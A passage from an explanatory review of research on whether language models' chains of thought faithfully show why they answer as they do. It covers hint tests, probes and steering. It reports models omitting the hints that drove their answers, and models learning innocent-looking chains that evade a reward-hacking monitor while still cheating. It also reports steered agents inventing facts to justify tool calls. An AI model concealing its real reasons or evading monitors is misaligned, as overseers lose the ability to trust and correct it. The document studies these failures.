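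When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and contained more remarks about their own knowledge and limits, whereas the models' wrong chains remained highly coherent. One plausible reason is that models learn to write from edited text, while people thinking aloud can't edit what they say. The difference may not be absolute, since Wang found more hesitation in failed chains on ARC puzzles. Even so, a reader who takes smooth reasoning as a sign of correct reasoning, as we often do with people, is more likely to misjudge a model.

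Li and colleagues also used successful attempts as templates. For a moral dilemma, the template had the model identify the conflicting positions, think of ways to resolve them, and then work out the consequences of each one. Using templates raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems overall, while weaker models did worse. The strong models could evidently carry out these steps but often didn't put them in this order on their own.

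### Do larger thinking budgets reduce biases?

If a chain of thought works like System 2 in people, more of it should weaken the biases that psychologists attribute to quick, intuitive judgement. Obada Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026 in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Kraishan compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each with thinking on and off, and the thinking and non-thinking versions of DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and Qwen3. The study set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and made 12,350 requests.

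Each of the 30 questions described a management decision in two versions, one neutral and one with a feature that tends to bias people, such as an irrelevant number. The model picked an option on a scale. If μ_C and μ_T are the average choices in the neutral and the altered version, and *n* is the number of options, the bias score is

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people. On an 11-point scale, a number that pulls the average choice up from 4 to 6, as it would for people, gives a score of 0.2. In the table, the effect size is the average score divided by its standard deviation.

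| Bias | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +1.89 |
| Framing (wording as a gain or a loss changes the choice) | −0.34 | −2.35 |
| Loss aversion (losses weigh more than equal gains) | −0.59 | −0.88 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.65 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing choice) | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | −0.42 |

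Only the anchoring score went in the same direction as in humans. The framing score clearly went in the opposite direction, and the other four scores are uncertain because each bias had only five questions.

More thinking didn't reliably reduce these biases. The thinking models' scores were on average 0.03 further from zero, in either direction, than their counterparts', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

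The amount of thinking varied much less than the limits did, however. Raising the limit eightfold increased Haiku's average only from 437 tokens to 620, GPT-5.1's from 116 to 118, and R1's from 1,555 to 1,617. Haiku's scores were flat, and it provides the best test because its thinking started from zero and its weights stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show what 8,000 tokens of thought would do, because no model averaged nearly that many.

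Some of these shifts may also not be biases. Kraishan remarks that someone who maximises the average payoff would be expected to produce the reversed loss-aversion scores. If so, a reasoner with no loss aversion wouldn't score 0 on those questions, and an overall measure of distance from 0 counts some sound choices as biased. The anchoring result avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence against the System 2 prediction. The comparison with people is still imperfect, since taking time to reason doesn't remove their belief bias either.

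An instruction to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but by an average of only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. With so few questions, the reduction could be due to chance.

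## Testing whether the written steps drive and disclose the answer

A chain of thought that resembles a person's reasoning may still be unfaithful. Researchers test for this by changing the chain or the question and checking how this affects the answer.

These tests of faithfulness check whether the answer depends on the written steps, so that different steps would have led to a different answer. They also check whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer, such as a remark in the prompt that pushed the model towards one option.

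A chain can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. A model might write a faulty chemistry argument for C and answer C because of that argument, without mentioning the professor. Another model might disclose the influence by writing "The professor says C, and I agree", but it would have answered C even without that sentence.

### Editing the chain

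In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. A 175-billion-parameter model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers then had another model insert a mistake into the chain, changing 24% to 20%, and let the original model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%. The answer to this question clearly depended on the chain.

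They also cut chains short and asked the model for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the whole chain, the remaining sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

The other two tests checked whether the chain helps in ways a reader couldn't see. A chain might encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers had another model paraphrase the chains without seeing the questions. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which is evidence against such encoding. The chain might also help just by letting the model do more computation, so the researchers replaced it with rows of dots, which didn't raise accuracy on any task. However, the model hadn't been trained to use dots, unlike the small models that Pfau and colleagues trained to compute with filler.

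### A score from early answers

Lanham and colleagues summarised the early answers in a single score. For a chain of *n* sentences, let *m_i* be how often the answer after *i* sentences matches the final answer. The score is the area between the curve of these values and 100%. With straight lines between the points, it is

score = (1/n) Σ_i [(1 − m_{i−1}) + (1 − m_i)] / 2,

where *i* runs from 1 to *n*.

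Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the early answers match the final one 40% of the time with no sentences, then 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% as each sentence is added. The score is about 0.33. A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answer at every point. The score can't get close to 1 because guesses sometimes match. With four answer options, a model that could only guess until the last sentence of a four-sentence chain would score about 0.66.

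The table shows the results for both the early answers and the inserted mistakes, along with the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Early-answer score | Inserted-mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
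| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in the three science sets. On LogiQA, the chain barely raised accuracy, yet answers depended on it more than answers did on any other task except algebra.

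Some of the scores are low simply because the questions are easy. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain of thought, so its two answers had to match on at least 92% of the questions.

This also complicates the study's best-known conclusion, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. But a larger model can answer more questions without a chain, so its answers with and without one will agree more often, even if it follows its chain whenever it writes one. Someone who can add 23 and 6 in their head may still rely on the sum they have just written down. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model depends on its chain, but an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored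 the chain or that it could reach the same answer without it.

### Removing knowledge from the model

Deleting a sentence from a chain, such as "Penguins are birds," doesn't remove the information from the model's weights, so the model can still use it. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the weights. They took one written step at a time and trained the model for five rounds to make that step less likely. Then they repeated the question and had the model answer without a chain. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful, and they counted a chain as faithful if it had at least one such step.

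They also scored each step by how much the probability of the original answer fell after the model unlearned that step. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the step scores 0.25.

The test works only if unlearning removes the right knowledge and little else. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning reduced a step's probability by 43% on average. It left 98.3% of answers to other questions from the same set unchanged, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

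Tutek and colleagues treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound, because unlearning may miss the knowledge that mattered, or the model may have several ways to reach the answer. The share could also be too high, since a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning a step changes the answer by accident 2% of the time, a five-step chain has about a 10% chance of passing by accident.

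The model answers without a chain in this test, so a changed answer shows that it relied on the knowledge in the step. It doesn't show that the model would have used the written text if given the chain. The steps that mattered most also weren't the ones people found plausible, so readers can't easily identify them.

### The effect of a single sentence

Reasoning models write chains of hundreds of sentences, and most of these probably have little effect. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of individual sentences by having the model continue the chain 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second case, they counted only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. If *p* is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and *q* the distribution with a replacement, the importance of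 the sentence is

Σ_a q(a) log(q(a) / p(a)).

This is 0 when the distributions are the same. If the sentence raises the chance of answering 19 from 40% to 70%, and all other answers are 20, its importance is about 0.19.

One problem in the study was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's chain of thought initially headed towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. The sentence where the model proposes another way to check the count can determine its answer, and the calculation that follows may then be almost inevitable.

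Bogdan and colleagues found roughly that pattern. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step had more effect than those that recalled facts or calculated. When they used the older method and forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, the calculations seemed to matter most. The older method attributes the effect to the sentence that states a result, even if an earlier sentence made that result likely. The main results come from only 20 chains, all by one 14-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems that it solved about half the time.

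Deleting a sentence from the chain may not remove its idea. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often restate a deleted idea later in the chain, and proposes a measure that counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. Without this adjustment, an idea that the model keeps restating can look unimportant.

In September 2026, Du and colleagues, whose work on Qwen3 models came up earlier, reported how well other language models could judge which steps matter. They counted a step as important if it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model in non-thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps met that threshold.

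Judges without special training did better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements allowed. Training helped mainly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. In those chains, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with only 8% to 16% in chains that ended in a correct answer. Part of this difference may arise because wrong chains often changed course at the step that announced the answer, which gave the judges an easy clue.

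A step can also be logically necessary without counting as important. If a model always works out the same subtotal, writing it down doesn't change the probability of any answer. So the judges' failure shows that the text is a poor guide to which steps decided the outcome, but it doesn't show that the other steps were unnecessary.

### Planted hints

To test whether a chain discloses what influenced the answer, researchers need to know of at least one influence, and the easiest way is to add one themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by rearranging multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that position. Their chains never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the answer, even when it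 was wrong. Across a range of tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including some that gave an answer outright. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to a lack of space.

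Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and for each one researchers pick a wrong option that the model didn't choose. They then ask again with a hint pointing to that option. The model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

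Some of the 40 answers might have changed without a hint, since models often answer differently on a second attempt. If asking again without the hint changes 8 answers to the same options, the hint probably caused only about 32 of the switches. If all 10 chains that mention the hint are among those 32, the corrected rate is 10/32, or about 31%.

### How much the count depends on the counter

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Five kinds added text to the prompt and together led models to switch to the hinted option 10,276 times. The sixth moved the hinted option to position A, and Young left it out of the main comparison because it rarely led models to switch.

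Young made no correction for chance, though the models ran with settings that reduce random variation. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as disclosure. One method searched for keywords and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. The table shows how often each method counted a chain as disclosing the hint.

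| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

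The largest gap is in cases involving a professor's opinion. A chain might begin "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then give an argument for C. The keyword method would count this as disclosure, but a judge might decide that the chain treats the professor's view as irrelevant. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the choice between them can change how models rank. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest disclosure rate with keywords and a panel (98.9%) but only the seventh highest with Sonnet (68.3%).

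With Sonnet as the judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters used per token explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen's group found. Young suggests that the hints in the newer test were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have been more lenient. In a third test, by Chua and Evans, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. A model's disclosure rate therefore depends on the test, so a quoted rate needs a description of the test behind it.

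Someone who reads only the final response, and not the chain, will miss most disclosures of the hint. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young argues that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short response may leave out every reason. To show suppression, we would need to know whether the responses omitted the hint more often than other reasons.

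### Chains that pass on a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful. They call many such chains incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a written account has to compress what happens in the network.

The researchers tested three small models and found the usual result that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. They then applied other tests to those same chains. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one Llama model. At least half of that model's testable chains also passed the unlearning test. This means that many chains that don't disclose the hint still pass a test of whether the answer depends on the chain.

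They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain written without the hint, and let *x_h* and *c_h* be the versions with it. If *P* is the probability of the hinted option,

direct effect = P(x_h, c) − P(x, c)

effect through the chain = P(x, c_h) − P(x, c).

Suppose the model initially gives the hinted option a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises it to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Keeping the original question but using the chain written under the hint raises it to 35%, an effect through the chain of 25 points. The model never sees the hint in the second case, so the hint's influence must come through the chain.

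When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect through the chain was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The chains therefore helped determine the answers, but they would still mislead a reader about why the model chose them. For example, if a model argues for C because a professor favoured C, but writes only chemical reasons, its chain drives the answer without disclosing where the argument came from. I would call that a failure of faithfulness, though a different one from writing steps that have no effect.

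Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and found that the chance of at least one chain mentioning the hint rose with the number of samples. For a Gemma model with the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. Random disclosure could produce the same rise. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random disclosure doesn't fit the rise, which they take as evidence that the chains were incomplete. Their other evidence is that the rate stayed almost flat for two less obvious hints, but that would also happen if each chain had only a tiny chance of mentioning them. In ordinary use a person reads one chain, and most of Gemma's single chains didn't mention the professor.

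Conversely, a chain can disclose an influence on the answer even when none of its steps clearly affects that answer. Du and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model judge whether people in 100 everyday conflicts were in the wrong, and added a cue that favoured one verdict. The model gave the favoured verdict 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. At least one step had a clear effect on the answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. In the remaining cued responses, no step had a clear effect, including any that mentioned the cue. When the model did mention the cue in these responses, the answer was already nearly certain.

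### Unfaithful chains without a planted hint

Hint tests are artificial, so they might exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in ordinary questions. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question names the rivers in the opposite order, with a sensible-looking chain each time. One such pair could be a slip, but if it happens repeatedly, something other than the lengths is influencing the answers, such as a tendency to say yes, and the chains don't mention it.

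This method needs no hint and no access to the model's internal activations, but it can only find cases where the model's answers contradict each other. A model that gives consistent answers might still have reached them through reasoning that its chains leave out.

Arcuschin's group also found errors that models corrected without saying so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. A model might write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 and get the correct perimeter of 30. The text doesn't explain the change from 16 to 13, so the answer can't have come from the written steps alone. On hard competition problems, some chains contained nonsensical leaps but still ended with the correct solution. Careful readers can catch such breaks, so they are less dangerous than a chain that reads coherently but omits the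 real cause of the answer.

### When the model needs the chain

Most planted hints are easy to use. If the prompt says that the answer is C, a model can copy it without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the chain. A hint could instead say that the correct option's number is the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4. A model that couldn't work this out in one pass would have to write that 7 × 13 is 91 and that the remainder is 3, and a reader would see where the answer came from.

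The main reply to the pessimistic results is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Du and colleagues attribute this finding to two sources from 2025: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues, and work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The results from 2023 suggest the same, since answers depended most on the chain in algebra, where the model did badly without one. Du and colleagues also found that more steps had a clear effect on the answer when the maths problems were harder.

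If a model needs the chain to reach its answer, the answer probably depends on the chain, but the chain is guaranteed to disclose only what the model has to write down. An agent planning a complicated fraud might have to write out the bank transfers in order, but not what made it consider fraud.

A chain that leaves out much of the computation can still be useful for monitoring if someone who reads it can detect the behaviour they care about. For example, a person or program watching an agent for fraud needs to see the transfers, not every influence on the decision. The monitor may also have several chances to detect misbehaviour. If an agent reveals its plan on 20% of turns, independently, the probability that the monitor will see it at least once in 15 turns is about 96%. However, the turns may not be independent, and reading more turns won't help if the agent never writes the plan down.

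A chain can pass a hint test for faithfulness and still be hard to monitor. It might mention the professor's hint every time but omit another factor the monitor was looking for.

Training can make chains less useful in this way. Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that chains could reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. But when they included a monitor's verdict in the reward, models learned to write innocent-looking chains and kept cheating. In the study by Chen's group, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of chains. These hints were easy to use, so the result fits the argument that models disclose mainly what they need to work out. A monitor can therefore miss simple forms of cheating entirely.

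### The case against chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues use this evidence to argue that a chain of thought alone is not an adequate explanation of a model's answer. They say that in a faithful chain, each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, every critical cause should be included, and the reasoning should be sound. The chain need not describe every internal operation, as long as it gets the important causes and their relations right.

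They note that the last condition, soundness, isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. A chain that accurately recorded a model's bad reasoning would fail the soundness condition, even though someone looking for the error would want that kind of explanation.

They also estimated how often researchers rely on chains as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain-of-thought or chain-based reasoning in the abstract. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and classified its claims. In 18.6% of the papers, the method relied on the chain as an account of the model's computation. In another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment relied on it, bringing the total to 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations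 but didn't base a method or claim on them.

The share was higher in some high-stakes fields, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, compared with 3 of 13 on law and finance. These groups are small, and the overall figure depends on how well GPT-4o could judge a paper from at most 12,000 characters of it. The count also covers only papers about chain of thought, so it can't be generalized to AI research as a whole. It includes papers that would be undermined if their chains were unfaithful, without measuring how many have unfaithful chains.

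The hint tests supply many clear failures, and even a few would be enough to show that we can't know why a model gave an answer just by reading a plausible chain. If the designers of a medical system present its chains as the reasons for a diagnosis, they need other evidence that the chains are the actual reasons.

The failure rates come mostly from tests designed to produce failures, and they vary greatly with the hint and the counting method, so they don't establish that chains are usually unfaithful in practice. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. That reply is reasonable when the question is whether to trust a chain without checking it, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often a particular system's chains mislead.

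Their argument from the design of transformers is weaker. They say a network computes along many paths at once, while a chain is a single sequence and so can capture at most one of them. But by their definition, a faithful chain only has to identify the important causes, and a single text can list several, just as a historian can describe five causes of a war that operated at the same time. The design may make faithful chains harder to produce, but it doesn't rule them out.

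They also doubt that better training will close the gap, and say there is no evidence that training for better performance makes explanations more faithful. But they cite a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-V3 mentioned hints only 7% of the time, far less often than R1. R1 is V3 with added training in reasoning, so the result is at least some evidence that such training can increase disclosure.

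Another objection is that faithfulness may be too strict a standard, since people also rationalise, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. They add that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its chain of thought, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways they can't, and shouldn't, inspect a person's thoughts.

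## Evidence from inside the model

In tests that edit the chain or the question, researchers see only the model's output. With the model's weights, they can also read its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Activations may contain information about the answer before the model writes it, so researchers can also use them to test whether a chain of thought leads to a decision or follows one already made.

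### How a probe reads an activation

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one for tool use, researchers run the model on many requests, save the activation at a chosen layer and position, and label it 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it didn't. They train the probe on these examples and leave the model unchanged. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

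p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

For an activation of (2, −1) and weights of (1.5, 0.5), the total is 2.5 and the probability of a tool call is about 92%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe. If an agent speaks at only 13% of the moments when it could, a probe that always predicts silence is right 87% of the time. Researchers therefore often use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the agent spoke than to a random case where it stayed silent. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

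Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. If a school puts its strongest pupils in room 2, the room number on an exam paper will predict the mark, even though the examiner ignores the room number. Activations also contain a lot of information about the prompt, so a probe might predict that a model won't call a tool just by detecting that the prompt lists no suitable tools, before the model has decided. One check is to train a second classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe is more accurate.

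### Steering as a test of cause

Steering tests whether the information matters by changing the activation and observing what the model does. Let μ₊ be the average activation before tool calls and μ₋ the average when the model doesn't call a tool. Researchers compute the difference between them and add a multiple of it to the activation *h*:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv.

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then *v* is (2, −1), and adding it once to the second average gives the first. A negative α has the opposite effect. If the model now calls a tool where it previously didn't, *v* can influence that choice.

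A large enough change to a model's activations in any direction might disrupt the model, so researchers also need to test a change of similar size in an unrelated direction. Even then, steering can't show that the model normally relies on the original direction as much as it does in the experiment.

### Answers that are readable before the text gives them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and report whether the model had indicated an answer yet. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

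Simple probes that read one token's activation did little better than chance. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. On the MMLU questions, both the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

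The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model keeps writing as though it were working out the answer when it is already strongly confident in one. When they asked R1 what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the chain began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading did not change.

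The results are good evidence that R1 didn't need its chain for many of the easy questions, since it gave the same answers when forced to respond early. They are weaker evidence of a mismatch between the text and the model's confidence. The text reader had to report "no answer" until the chain indicated one, so it was bound to lag behind the probe at first. Reasoning that continues after the model is confident may also serve as a check, which can be worthwhile even at 90% confidence.

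The researchers also looked at reversals, steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. On one question about Python, R1 first leaned towards the answer for an older version of the language. R1 then wrote that the versions differed, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues report that reversals occurred almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but their figures show a smaller difference. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Reversals made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the rest. If both groups of responses had the same number of steps on average, the consistently confident ones would contain about a quarter of all reversals.

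Reversals also didn't consistently follow shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reversals tended to come before the shifts. Reversals are therefore a sign that the model was less certain over the response as a whole, but an individual "wait" may not mark a change in its answer.

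A probe that detects when the answer has settled can also save computation, without training the model to decide when to think. Stopping early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how much accuracy a designer is willing to lose. In the detailed results for R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original performance.

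### The point of commitment

On harder problems, the answer may settle partway through the chain. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point by cutting off chains after each sentence and forcing an answer. They recorded the model's confidence in each forced answer and whether that answer matched the final one. If *p_i* is the confidence after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, *p_i* − *p_{i−1}*.

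Suppose a chain has five sentences and the confidence develops like this:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The third sentence raises the confidence by 0.70, so it is the boundary, and the last two sentences come after the answer has settled.

Real chains often had a jump like this. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's chains, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. Many of these steps contained hedging and rechecking.

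Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. That removed the easy recall questions, on which R1's answer was readable from the start.

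A further experiment tested the boundary by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought for the AIME 2025 maths problems. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing numbers before the boundary did far more damage, but the setup made later changes easier to recover from. When the researchers changed later numbers, the model still had the correct working from earlier in the chain. When they changed earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later working to correct the error. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model does take the later steps into account, even though they seldom change the answer as originally written.

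Forcing an answer also finds only the point where the model can state the result. An earlier sentence may already have made that result likely, as in Bogdan and colleagues' problem about binary digits, so the step that decided the answer can come before that point.

The model often made real revisions in the steps before the boundary. In many chains, it was briefly confident in a different answer, and these chains were more than twice as long as those in which it went straight to its final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same maths problem several times, it tended to consider the same temporary answers, so these were apparently attempts at a solution rather than random noise.

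Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary answer or its final one. In the two best cases across the models and tasks, stopping when the probe detected the final answer saved a median of 55% of the chain. In one of those cases, the probe missed the boundary in a quarter of chains and fired too early in 16%. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems, one setting saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though stopping early saved only 6%.

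### Tool calls decided before thinking

Unlike these two studies, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) involved agents, whose chains end in an action. The researchers tested whether an agent's decision to call a tool is readable before the agent starts to think, using two reasoning models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) and two sets of requests (When2Call and BFCL). For some requests, one of the available tools could do the job. For others, the model had to answer directly, ask for more information or explain that it couldn't help.

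A simple probe predicted the decision before the model wrote any thinking tokens, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell early in the chain, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The probe's first prediction matched its last more than 80% of the time, so thinking may have changed some of the decisions.

Steering then flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The table shows the share flipped in thinking mode at the strongest setting.

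| Model | Test | Steered away from a tool | Steered towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated direction with similar activation sizes flipped none, so the effect wasn't just general disruption.

In one example, a user asked the agent to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the agent explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it noted the same mismatch in its chain of thought, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other models classified how the chains changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these they found that Qwen had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

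Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models can encode a decision before they deliberate and then rationalise it. The chains clearly did a poor job of explaining why the steered models acted as they did. But the steering is weaker evidence that decisions normally precede thinking, because the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote its chain, so it could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. Qwen's decisions also flipped more often with thinking on than off (62% against 29% when steered towards using a tool on When2Call), which is what we would expect if the chain amplified the effect of steering. Steering only the activation just before the chain would better distinguish the two explanations.

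The pushes were also strong, up to 12 times the average difference between the two kinds of activation, and up to 30 times for GLM on BFCL. A model that changes its decision when pushed this hard may depend much less on the same direction in normal use.

### An agent that decides at the end

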